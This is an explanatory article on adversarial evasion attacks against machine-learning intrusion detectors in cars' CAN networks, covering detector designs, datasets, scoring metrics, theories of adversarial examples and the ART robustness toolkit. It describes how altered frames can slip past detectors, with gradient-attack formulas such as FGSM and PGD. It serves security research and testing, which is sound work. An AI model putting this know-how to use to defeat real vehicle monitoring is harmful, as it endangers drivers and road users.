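# Adversarial evasion of machine-learning intrusion detectors in vehicles, and how robustness toolkits test for it

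## How cars' internal networks are monitored for intrusions

An automotive intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that reads the traffic on a car's internal network and labels it as normal or malicious. Many detectors in the research literature use machine learning. Their models learn from recorded traffic what normal or malicious messages look like, then classify new ones. A small, deliberate change to an input can make a model misclassify it, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. An evasion is an attack in which the detector classifies an altered malicious message as normal. Researchers test for this weakness with open-source software such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library for testing and hardening models.

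### The CAN bus and its missing authentication

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), which control parts such as the engine, brakes and lights. Most of them exchange data over the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, a shared line that the supplier Robert Bosch developed in 1986. Any ECU can transmit when the line is idle, and every other ECU on the line receives the message.

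A CAN message is called a frame. *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research* (Verma, Iannacone and colleagues, 2020) describes its main parts. An 11-bit identifier indicates what kind of data the frame carries and sets its priority. If two units start to transmit at once, the frame with the lower identifier goes first. The data field, or payload, holds up to eight bytes, and a length code gives the number of bytes. Other bits help detect transmission errors.

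A payload usually packs together several values, called signals, such as the engine speed, the vehicle speed and the odometer reading. Each manufacturer decides which bits encode which signal and keeps the scheme secret, so researchers who record a bus have to work out what the bytes mean. Other features of the traffic are easier to learn. Each identifier normally belongs to a single control unit, which usually sends it at a fixed rate. In an example from Verma and colleagues, the angles of the accelerator and brake pedals go out every hundredth of a second.

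CAN's designers assumed a closed network that outsiders could not reach, and they included neither authentication nor encryption. Nothing in a frame proves who sent it, so a control unit cannot tell a genuine frame from a forged one with the same identifier. The network is no longer closed, because cars now have Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and mobile data connections as well as a diagnostic port. In 2015 the security researchers Miller and Valasek attacked a Jeep Cherokee remotely.

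Engineers have tried to add authentication by retrofitting integrity checks and dedicated security chips, but Zenden, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks*, judge that most of these measures have not spread widely or protect only part of the system. CAN is not about to disappear either, because it is simple and cheap, and new parts work with old ones. A detector is attractive because it can monitor the bus without any change to the frames.

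What it has to listen for depends on the attack. Researchers sort attacks on the bus into three groups:

- **Fabrication** adds forged frames. The genuine control unit keeps transmitting, so the bus carries contradictory frames and the identifier turns up more often than it should.
- **Suspension** silences a control unit, and its frames go missing.
- **Masquerade** combines the two. The attacker silences a unit and sends forged frames in its place at the usual rate.

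A detector that only measures how often each identifier appears can catch fabrication and suspension attacks. A masquerade attack leaves message timing unchanged, so detecting it requires examining the payload or physical traits of the sender, such as its voltage. Much of the work on evasion therefore concerns detectors that analyze payloads.

### What the detectors take in and put out

The simplest detectors apply hand-written rules, such as checking that frames with a given identifier have the right number of bytes. Rules run fast but cover only what their writers foresaw. Learned detectors come in two broad types. Supervised classifiers train on frames labeled normal or malicious. Anomaly detectors train only on normal traffic and flag whatever departs from it.

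Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, built five supervised classifiers that label each frame in isolation. Each classifier takes the frame's payload as eight numbers between 0 and 255. The decision tree compares individual bytes with a series of thresholds until it reaches a label. The random forest and "extra trees" models each combine the results of many randomised trees. XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors of the earlier ones. The neural network passes the eight numbers through successive weighted sums, using four hidden layers of 16 neurons, and produces a single score for the frame.

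None of these five receives the identifier, the arrival time or the previous frame, so if an attacker records a genuine payload and replays it later, the input to the model is identical to the original. A designer can relax this limit by choosing different inputs. Zenden and colleagues gave their own single-frame neural network the identifier and the time since the last frame with that identifier. They also tested a convolutional network, a type of model common in image recognition. It reads a grid made from the identifiers of 29 consecutive frames, so it has access to their order but not their payloads.

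The most common anomaly detectors are trained on normal traffic to do one of two tasks. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. A predictor takes a run of frames and forecasts the next one. Either model should do well on normal frames and badly on unusual ones. The difference between the model's output and the real frame is the anomaly score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

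Many of these models contain recurrent layers, which carry information from one frame to the next. The two usual kinds are long short-term memory (LSTM) layers and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have fewer parameters.

Hanselmann, Dormann and colleagues (2019) developed CANet at Bosch and its subsidiary ETAS. It works on decoded signals and keeps a separate LSTM for each identifier. When a frame arrives, the LSTM for its identifier updates its part of a shared memory that represents the state of the whole bus. The network then reconstructs the frame's signals from that memory. Each signal's score is the squared difference between its reconstructed and true values. The alarm threshold is the 99.99th percentile of those scores on normal traffic held back from training, and a single signal above its threshold triggers an alarm. Because the memory covers all identifiers, CANet can detect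 when one signal becomes inconsistent with another that physically depends on it.

A signal that arrives every hundredth of a second produces 360,000 readings an hour, and about 36 of them would exceed a threshold set at the 99.99th percentile in normal driving. Zenden and colleagues set the threshold of their LSTM predictor at the 99th percentile, which would give about 3,600 at the same rate. Hanselmann and colleagues accept that their score may need refinement for use in a car, where they think no false alarm is tolerable. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes evasion easier, since an attacker only has to bring the score below the threshold.

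*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) compares six anomaly detectors that read payloads. One is a small autoencoder that reads a single frame, so it cannot detect a replay. Another, CANdito, is a larger autoencoder with LSTM layers that reconstructs 40 frames at a time. The remaining four, two with LSTM layers and two with GRUs, read 39 frames and predict the fortieth. All but the small autoencoder track how a signal changes across frames, but their inputs don't include arrival times.

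| Detector | Input | Output | Timing | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, tree ensembles and neural network (Hossain and Moriano) | Payload bytes of one frame | Label for the frame | No | No |
| Neural network (Zenden and colleagues) | One frame, with the time since the last one of its identifier | Label for the frame | One interval | No |
| Convolutional network (Zenden and colleagues) | Identifiers of 29 frames | Label for the group | Only through how often an identifier recurs | Yes |
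| Small autoencoder (Longari and colleagues) | Signals of one frame | Reconstruction error | No | No |
| CANdito (Longari and colleagues) | Signals of 40 frames | Reconstruction error for the window | No | Yes |
| LSTM and GRU predictors (Longari and colleagues) | Signals of 39 frames | Prediction error for the next frame | No | Yes |

### The public recordings

Few researchers can safely attack a moving car, so most train and test their detectors on a handful of public recordings. Verma, Bridges and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data*, catalogue most of them. Five recur in work on evasion, three of them from the Hacking and Countermeasure Research Lab (HCRL):

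- **ROAD**, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, has about three and a half hours of traffic from one car, most of its attacks real ones whose physical effect the team confirmed, and masquerades that the team simulated by deleting the genuine frames afterwards.
- **ReCAN**, which Zago, Longari and colleagues (2020), in *ReCAN Data*, published, holds raw and decoded traffic from several cars and trucks; the part that Longari and colleagues use contains no attacks, so they add synthetic ones.
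- **Car Hacking**, from HCRL, covers one Hyundai Sonata under flooding, random messages and forged gear and engine-speed readings, with a label on every injected frame.
- **Survival**, which Han, Kwak and Kim (2018), in *Anomaly intrusion detection method for vehicular networks based on survival analysis*, released at HCRL, has about twelve minutes of normal and attack traffic from three cars.
- **OTIDS**, the oldest HCRL set, has just over an hour of traffic from a Kia Soul, with flooding, random messages and a disputed "impersonation" attack.

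These sets have flaws that limit what a result on them can say about a car on the road.

### Evasion, poisoning and induced false alarms

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by when they happen. In evasion, the attacker changes the input while the trained model is in use, without changing the model itself. In poisoning, the attacker makes the model faulty during training by inserting or altering training examples or by tampering with the model's parameters.

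An attacker needs control of a node on the bus to evade a car's detector, but poisoning the detector requires getting doctored frames into the developer's training data. Longari and colleagues point out that these frames often have to get past human experts or an earlier version of the detector.

An attacker can also induce a false alarm by altering a benign frame, while the detector is in use, so that it gets flagged. NIST's definition of evasion includes this, because it covers any altered input that changes the prediction to one the attacker chose. Longari and colleagues use the word only for malicious frames that escape detection and remain malicious. Their narrower definition is more useful for cars because it separates missed attacks from false alarms, which have different consequences, and excludes forged frames that get past the detector only because the changes made them harmless.

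False alarms can also do damage. Depending on its design, a car might respond to an alarm by telling the driver to stop or see a mechanic. Zenden and colleagues add that nobody can handle such incidents remotely, as security staff would on an office network, and that an automatic response to false alerts could put large numbers of vehicles out of service. Hossain and Moriano therefore test for false alarms as well as missed attacks, by altering both benign and malicious frames. Longari and colleagues alter only malicious frames, so their experiments cannot change the number of false alarms.

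### What the attacker knows

The more an attacker knows about the detector, the more easily they can find a change that evades it. The usual scale of attacker knowledge has three levels. In NIST's version, a white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's design and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, for instance knowing the design but not the trained parameters.

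Few real attackers would have white-box knowledge, but evaluators test this scenario to see how a detector performs in the worst case. An attacker who knows less can train a surrogate model that resembles the target (some papers call the surrogate an oracle) and prepare the altered messages against it. This approach relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made against one model to fool another.

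Studies define white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers differently, so comparing results under the same label has to begin with what each attacker could access. In Longari and colleagues' experiments, the grey-box attacker has the detector's training data but not its design, and trains a surrogate model on the same data. Their black-box attacker has neither and trains the surrogate on separate data, which in practice might come from a car of the same make and model. Zenden and colleagues' black-box attacker has much more access. It is connected to the target car's bus, sends messages, observes how the detector labels them and uses those labels to train the surrogate. Hossain and Moriano assume white-box knowledge, but they prepare the altered frames against a neural network and then reuse them on the tree models, so their test of the tree models measures whether the attack transfers.

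### How to score a detector

A malicious frame that a detector flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it misses is a false negative (FN). A benign frame that it passes is a true negative (TN), and one that it flags is a false positive (FP). The table below gives invented results for 10,000 frames, of which 3% are malicious. That is close to the 3.2% (49,663 of 1,551,508 frames) in the ROAD data that Hossain and Moriano used.

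| | Flagged as malicious | Passed as normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious frames | 150 (TP) | 150 (FN) | 300 |
| Benign frames | 97 (FP) | 9,603 (TN) | 9,700 |

Accuracy is the share of all frames that the detector labels correctly, here 9,753 out of 10,000, or 97.5%. The figure looks excellent for a detector that misses half of all attacks. A program that never raised an alarm would score 97.0% on the same traffic. With so few malicious frames, accuracy mostly measures how the detector treats benign ones. Other measures bring out the problem:

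- **Recall**, the share of malicious frames that the detector catches, is TP / (TP + FN) = 50%.
- The **false negative rate** is the share that it misses, FN / (TP + FN), also 50% here. The two always add up to 100%.
- The **false positive rate**, the share of benign frames that it flags, is FP / (FP + TN) = 1%.
- **Precision**, the share of alarms that are justified, is TP / (TP + FP) = 61%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which gives 0.55.
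- The **Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)** uses all four cells: (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). It runs from −1 for a detector that is always wrong to +1 for one that is always right, and here it is 0.54.

A program that never raises an alarm has a recall and an F1 of 0. The MCC formula divides zero by zero in that case, but Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, show that 0 is the sensible value. Classifying by coin toss also has an expected MCC of 0. They recommend MCC over both accuracy and F1 because a high MCC requires good results on both benign and malicious cases.

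The proportion of malicious frames in the test also affects the scores. Zenden and colleagues discarded normal messages until the two classes were about equal, a common step that keeps a model from favouring the larger class. If the detector in the table were tested on 300 malicious and 300 benign frames and made errors at the same rates, its accuracy would fall from 97.5% to 74.5%, while its F1 would rise from 0.55 to 0.66. Its MCC would barely change, from 0.54 to 0.56. An F1 from a balanced test therefore tends to overstate how well a detector will perform in use, where most traffic is benign.

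When a model classifies windows of frames, researchers must decide how many malicious frames make a window count as an attack. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, require only one, whereas Zenden and colleagues require five. Koltai and colleagues warn that scoring by window can make a detector look better than it is, because one decision covers many frames. When they tried to reproduce a widely cited detector, they also found that its published table had apparently swapped the true positives and the true negatives, which inflated its scores. The detector's developers confirmed the inconsistency.

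Tests with altered inputs also use the attack success rate (ASR), which Hossain and Moriano define as the share of altered frames that the detector misclassifies. Counting only altered frames, they calculate it as FN / (TP + FN) for malicious frames and FP / (FP + TN) for benign ones. These are the formulas for the false negative and false positive rates, so the ASR includes frames that the detector would have misclassified anyway. If a tester altered all 300 malicious frames in the example and the detector then missed 210 of them, the ASR would be 70%, although the detector had missed 150 before the alterations, which raised the number missed by only 60.

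## Why small input changes can flip a detector's verdict

A small alteration can change a detector's verdict partly because of how the trained model divides up its possible inputs. The attack success rate does not explain this effect.

### The boundary and the distance to it

A frame with eight payload bytes can be represented as a point in eight-dimensional space, with one dimension per byte. A classifier divides this space into regions it labels normal or malicious, separated by a decision boundary. Training places most of the recorded frames on the correct side of the boundary but does not ensure that they are far from it. A small change to the bytes of a malicious frame near the boundary can therefore move it into the region labeled normal.

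An input's distance to the decision boundary is easy to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b: s(x) = w·x + b. If a positive score means malicious and a negative one means benign, the boundary is the flat surface where s(x) = 0, and the absolute value of the score is the input's margin. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) gives the straight-line distance to the boundary as the margin divided by the length of w, and the shortest path runs parallel to w. A neural network's boundary is usually curved and has no such simple distance formula, so testers search for a nearby point on the other side.

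Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the standard definition of what they are searching for. Let f be the classifier, x the original input and ε the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. The altered input x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

In the targeted version, f(x′) must also equal a class the attacker chose. With only two labels, the two versions are the same. Flipping the label of a malicious frame is an evasion, and flipping the label of a benign one is an induced false alarm. The input's true class must also stay the same, a condition the formula leaves out. For an image, this means a person would still recognise what it shows.

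The symbol ‖δ‖ₚ stands for the size of the change, and two common measures of it are the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single feature, and the L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). Adding 1 to each of four bytes gives an L∞ size of 1 and an L2 size of 2. Adding 2 to a single byte gives 2 on both measures. An L∞ budget lets every feature change by the full ε at once, whereas under an L2 budget, a larger change to one feature leaves less room to change the others.

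*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and that no change within the budget can flip. Testers usually can't try every possible change, so they report the share of inputs on which their attacks failed. A stronger attack might have succeeded on some of these, so the reported figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Withstanding one weak attack is therefore little evidence that a detector is robust.

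### Finding a change that works

Attackers adapt a calculation used in training. The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on input x when the correct label is y. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead, as Zenden and colleagues explain for their CAN detector. This gradient, ∇ₓJ, has one number per feature. A large positive number means that a slight increase in that feature would raise the loss steeply, and raising the loss far enough makes the model wrong.

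A small input change δ raises the loss J by roughly ∇ₓJ·δ. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive the largest rise possible under each kind of limit on δ. Under an L∞ limit of ε, the attacker moves every feature by ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and the loss rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Under an L2 limit of ε, the attacker moves the input along the gradient, and the loss rises by ε times the gradient's length.

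The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the L∞ case. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as a cheap way of producing adversarial examples, since it needs one gradient and one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an L2 counterpart that divides the gradient by its length instead of taking the sign of each component.

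A single step is the best choice only if the gradient stays the same along the way. The basic iterative method (BIM) allows for a changing gradient by taking several smaller steps, each of size α, and recalculating every time:

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here "clip" keeps each feature within ε of its original value. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the iterative version to Kurakin and colleagues. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update, but instead of clipping the input, it projects it to the nearest point within the budget, so it works for either norm. Hossain and Moriano note that PGD, unlike BIM, starts from a random point within the budget. A search from one starting point can get stuck, so Stevinson and colleagues repeat theirs from several.

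DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, estimates the smallest input change that will flip a model's label. It treats the nearby decision boundary as flat, steps towards it and repeats until the label changes, with no fixed limit on the size of the change. Other methods use only the model's outputs, comparing its scores or labels on many slightly different inputs to work out where the boundary lies.

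### A worked example

In an invented linear classifier with abstract features, every weight has size 0.5, some positive and some negative. A malicious input has a score of 1.0, so an attacker has to lower the score by more than 1.0 to flip the verdict. The attacker can change each feature by at most 0.05. The best choice is to reduce the features with positive weights and increase those with negative weights by the full 0.05, which lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 per feature.

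| Features | Fall in score | New score | Verdict | Typical shift if the signs were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Malicious | 0.07 |
| 64 | 1.6 | −0.6 | Normal | 0.2 |

No feature changes by more than 0.05 in either row, but with more than 40 features, that is enough to flip the verdict. Random noise is a poor test of robustness because most of the contributions cancel out when the signs are random (last column). With 64 features, a flip would take a shift five times the typical size.

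The example works because it assumes that the score is exactly linear, and that the attacker knows the sign of every weight and can change each feature independently, in either direction and by fractional amounts. It also assumes that the weights and the margin stay the same size however many features there are, which may not be true of real models.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues dispute the assumption that weights stay the same size as inputs are added. Engineers normally start training with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs, making a typical weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. If the weights are 0.5 with 8 features, they should be about 0.18 with 64. The score then falls by 0.57, which is too little to flip the verdict; a flip would take more than 200 features. Vulnerability still grows with the number of inputs d, but in proportion to √d.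 Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for a wide class of networks at the start of training. In their experiments, the effect persisted after training, though a strong enough penalty on large gradients removed it.

Tanay and Griffin dispute the assumption that the margin stays constant as features are added. If the new features resemble the old ones, the margin grows in proportion to the change in the score. A margin of 1.0 with 8 features would become 8.0 with 64, and the fall of 1.6 would still be a fifth of the margin. They tested this by enlarging images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. The changes that fooled a linear classifier were just as visible on the large images as on the small ones.

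### Local linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks share the weakness of the linear classifier in the example. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because this makes training easier, but it also means that many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. If so, one gradient step should usually be enough to find a change that flips the verdict, and simple linear models should be vulnerable too.

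Experiments supported both predictions. The FGSM experiments used handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.25, which leaves the digits legible. A linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on the altered ones. A neural network that sorted all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the average size of a network's gradient closely tracked its vulnerability.

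*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the assumption of linearity. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that each small region of the input space has its own linear formula. The paper computed every such region on the straight line between an image and its FGSM version. The line crossed many regions, generally more than a line in a random direction did, whereas under strict linearity it would have stayed inside one. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the start by more than 250% on average.

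This rules out the strict version of the linear theory. FGSM can still succeed, because it only needs the first gradient to point in a useful direction. But a curved loss would help explain why iterated attacks beat single-step ones, a result that Salvatore and colleagues count against the linear theory.

Linearity is also not enough to make a classifier vulnerable to small changes. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear classifier on images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either all black or all white. The classifier learned to ignore the noise. An attacker would have to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes. The model therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it has 10,000 inputs.

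### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the cause lies in the data. They define a feature as any function g(x) that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, meaning that E[y·g(x)] is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst change within the budget. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a model will learn useful features whether or not they are robust. An attacker can then change the input so that the non-robust features point to the wrong label.

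"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that a standard network would assign it to a different class, and relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal ones. It classified 63.3% correctly when the new labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real images.

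The theory would also explain transferability, since two models trained on similar data should pick up similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs and found that those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by transferred examples.

They don't claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they cite Nakkiran, who built examples that neither transfer to other networks nor contain anything useful for a new network to learn. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common such cases are. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If an altered image hardly changed the copies' average output, they attributed the attack to a quirk of the one network and called it an adversarial bug. When changes were limited to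 1/255 of the pixel range, 64.3% of the successful examples on CIFAR-10 had little effect on the copies. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. The fragile-feature account therefore fits larger changes much better than the smallest ones.

Robust and fragile features may also be hard to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features, though they look meaningless by themselves, are entangled with patterns that people would recognise.

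This account implies that an intrusion detector can learn clues from its training data that an attacker can easily change. Suppose every forged frame in a recording has the same value in one byte. That value helps the detector identify forged frames in any test on the same recording, but it stops helping as soon as an attacker picks a different value.

### The shape of the boundary

Tanay and Griffin give a geometric explanation. Real data vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting a model's decision boundary along a direction in which the data barely vary can bring it very close to every input, while accuracy on ordinary data hardly changes. In one of their calculations, the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in another, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. If their explanation is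 right, regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting tiny variations in the training data, should remove the most extreme adversarial examples. It did so in their experiments with linear classifiers, which are much simpler than deep networks.

Salvatore and colleagues (2026) estimated the dimension of the region that a network confidently assigns to a class. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. The real images of one class vary in only about 10 or 20 of them, depending on the measure, but the region that a standard network assigned to the class extended in about 3,060. A region that fills nearly the whole space is close to every point, so any image lies near the region of any other class. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust, as the theory predicts. This correlation and the simplified geometric model don't prove that shrinking the regions would make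 a network robust.

Another recent theory is that adversarial examples can arise from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A change aimed at one concept then disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues make the weaker claim that it is sufficient but not necessary. In their small artificial networks, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

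The accounts are partly compatible, since a model could be nearly linear and also rely on fragile features. Salvatore and colleagues note that researchers have reached no consensus.

### How far the theory fits CAN traffic

Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers, which take thousands of inputs, whereas Hossain and Moriano's classifiers take eight. Theories that attribute the problem to a large number of dimensions predict little trouble for such a small model, so if small changes still flip its verdict, the cause is more likely to be fragile features or a badly placed boundary. Superposition of classes is also an unlikely cause in a detector with only two labels, although its hidden layers could still store overlapping concepts.

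More inputs don't always give an attacker the freedom that the worked example assumes. Zenden and colleagues convert each message to binary, which turns eight payload bytes into 64 inputs. But a bit is either 0 or 1, so the smallest valid change to it is 1, twenty times the 0.05 in the example. A detector that reads 40 frames at once has hundreds of inputs, but an attacker who forges only some of the frames controls only the inputs from those frames.

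Bytes are whole numbers, but gradient methods assume that inputs can take any value. Hossain and Moriano therefore limit each altered byte to the range 0 to 255 and convert it back to an integer before testing it. Rounding can undo a fractional change or leave the frame on the side of the decision boundary where the detector still catches it, so an attack counts as successful only if it evades the detector after rounding.

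#### What counts as a small change

Goodfellow and colleagues used the L∞ norm on images because a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than a pixel's precision. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which loses any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. In a vehicle message, however, each payload byte is an exact value, and even a change of 1 can matter. If a signal occupies two bytes, adding 1 to the lower byte changes the signal by 1, while adding 1 to the upper byte changes it by 256, yet the L∞ norm gives both changes the same size.

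Changing an identifier produces a different kind of message, and changing the time since the last frame means transmitting at another moment. Zenden and colleagues therefore choose which features may change for each type of attack, so that the altered messages can still carry it out. Hossain and Moriano do not change the identifier or the length, and state that their limit on the payload does not guarantee that a frame keeps its meaning.

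The definition of an adversarial example implicitly requires that the change leave the input's true class the same. Anyone can check this for a picture of a dog, but checking it for a CAN frame requires knowing the manufacturer's secret encoding of the bytes. Without this check, a test can count frames that have become harmless as evasions.

#### Models without a gradient or a class boundary

A decision tree's output stays constant until a byte crosses one of its thresholds, and then it jumps. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so FGSM can't use it to choose a change to the input. A small change can still flip the verdict, such as from 127 to 128 if the tree splits at 127.5. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make a related point about networks with hidden gradients, noting that other researchers broke these defences by substituting an approximate gradient. If a tree resists frames that Hossain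 and Moriano prepared against their neural network, it may be robust, or the frames may have transferred badly.

An anomaly detector's decision boundary is the set of inputs whose anomaly score a(x) equals the alarm threshold τ, even though the detector has no malicious class. The margin of an attack is a(x) − τ. Gradient methods can use the gradient of the anomaly score, so they apply with little change as long as the score is differentiable. Unlike a classifier's boundary, this one moves whenever an engineer adjusts the threshold, with no retraining. The fragile-feature theory fits anomaly detectors less well because it defines a useful feature by its agreement with the labels, and these detectors train without malicious examples.

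When a detector predicts the next frame, a forged frame can affect more than one verdict, a complication that single images do not have. For example, a detector might read 39 frames, forecast the fortieth and then move forward by one frame. It first tests a forged frame against its forecast, then uses that frame as input for the next 39 forecasts. A change that brings the forged frame's score below the threshold can make a later forecast worse and set off an alarm on a genuine frame, so an attacker has to avoid an alarm in 40 verdicts for each forged frame.

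## How robustness toolkits work and how a test is run

A robustness toolkit is a software library of ready-made attacks, such as FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, that lets evaluators test a trained model without programming each attack. Many toolkits also include defences and measures of robustness. Hossain and Moriano used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) for their tests on the ROAD recording, and other CAN studies have used ART or an older library, CleverHans.

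### ART's origin and upkeep

IBM Research developed ART and released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the code. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes its design. Version 1.0 extended the library from deep learning to conventional models, and from images to other data, including tables, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* announcement of a later version. ART could then also test the many CAN detectors that are conventional models and read each frame as a row of numbers.

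IBM contributed ART to the LF AI & Data Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in June 2020, and the project reached the foundation's "graduated" stage in February 2022. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined the upkeep of 28 toolkits. It counted a toolkit as active if its developers had changed the main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Only five toolkits qualified, including ART.

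Development has slowed since. The latest release is 1.20.1, from July 2025. When the tracking site OpenTrain checked the code on 9 June 2026, the last update was 180 days old, at the study's limit. The Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* dashboard still listed the project as active in October 2026, but rated its health "fair", at 43 points out of 65, mainly because development was slow. Three active maintainers can approve changes.

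Evaluators should record which version of ART they use. More than a third of recent downloads were of older versions, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page, so two studies that both name ART may have run different code. Version 1.20.0 removed support for two older machine-learning libraries, TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* page, although ART's online documentation still lists both. In versions up to 1.20.1, one component loads model files without a safety restriction, which releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists as a critical vulnerability. Evaluators should therefore open only model files they trust.

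### The parts of the toolbox

ART connects to a model through a wrapper, a piece of code that gives models from different libraries the same interface. The simplest wrapper provides the shape of the input, the range of allowed values and a function that returns predictions, which is enough for black-box attacks. White-box attacks need a wrapper that also calculates gradients. Nicolae and colleagues included a wrapper for any Python function that returns predictions, so an evaluator can test a complete detector, including the steps that turn raw frames into features, without access to its internals.

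The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) documentation lists wrappers for neural networks and for tree-based models from scikit-learn, XGBoost and other libraries. It has no category for anomaly detectors. An evaluator can present an autoencoder to ART as a two-label classifier, but a white-box test has to use the anomaly score, because a yes-or-no output has no useful gradient.

| Model | Gradient attacks | Attacks that use only outputs | Other tests in ART |
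|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Yes | Yes | Gradient-based metrics; certification of some networks |
| Single decision tree | No | Yes | An attack designed for trees; verification |
| Random forest, extra trees, XGBoost | No | Yes | Verification |
| Any other model behind a Python function | No | Yes | None specific to the model |

The attack module covers four threats: evasion, poisoning, extraction (copying a model) and inference (recovering information about the training data). The documentation lists more than 50 evasion attacks, though some are the same method written for different libraries, and others apply only to images, sound or video.

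ART sorts its defences by where they act. Preprocessors change the input before it reaches the model, for example by reducing its precision. Trainers change how the model learns, mostly through adversarial training. Transformers produce a modified model, and postprocessors change the model's output. Detectors are meant to recognise altered inputs. Many of the preprocessors, such as JPEG and MP3 compression, have no obvious use on CAN frames.

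The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* page describes four measures that could apply to an intrusion detector:

- **Empirical robustness** is the average size of the smallest change with which a chosen attack succeeds. A weak attack needs larger changes, which makes the model look more robust.
- **Loss sensitivity** uses the gradient to estimate how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the input.
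- **CLEVER** samples gradients around an input to estimate how far away the nearest adversarial example is. It needs no attack, but the result is an estimate and not a guarantee.
- **Tree verification** calculates a distance within which no change can flip the label of a tree-based model.

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Verification gives a lower bound because it covers every change within a given distance, including those no known attack finds. For payload bytes, a guaranteed distance of less than 1 is useless, since a byte cannot change by less than 1.

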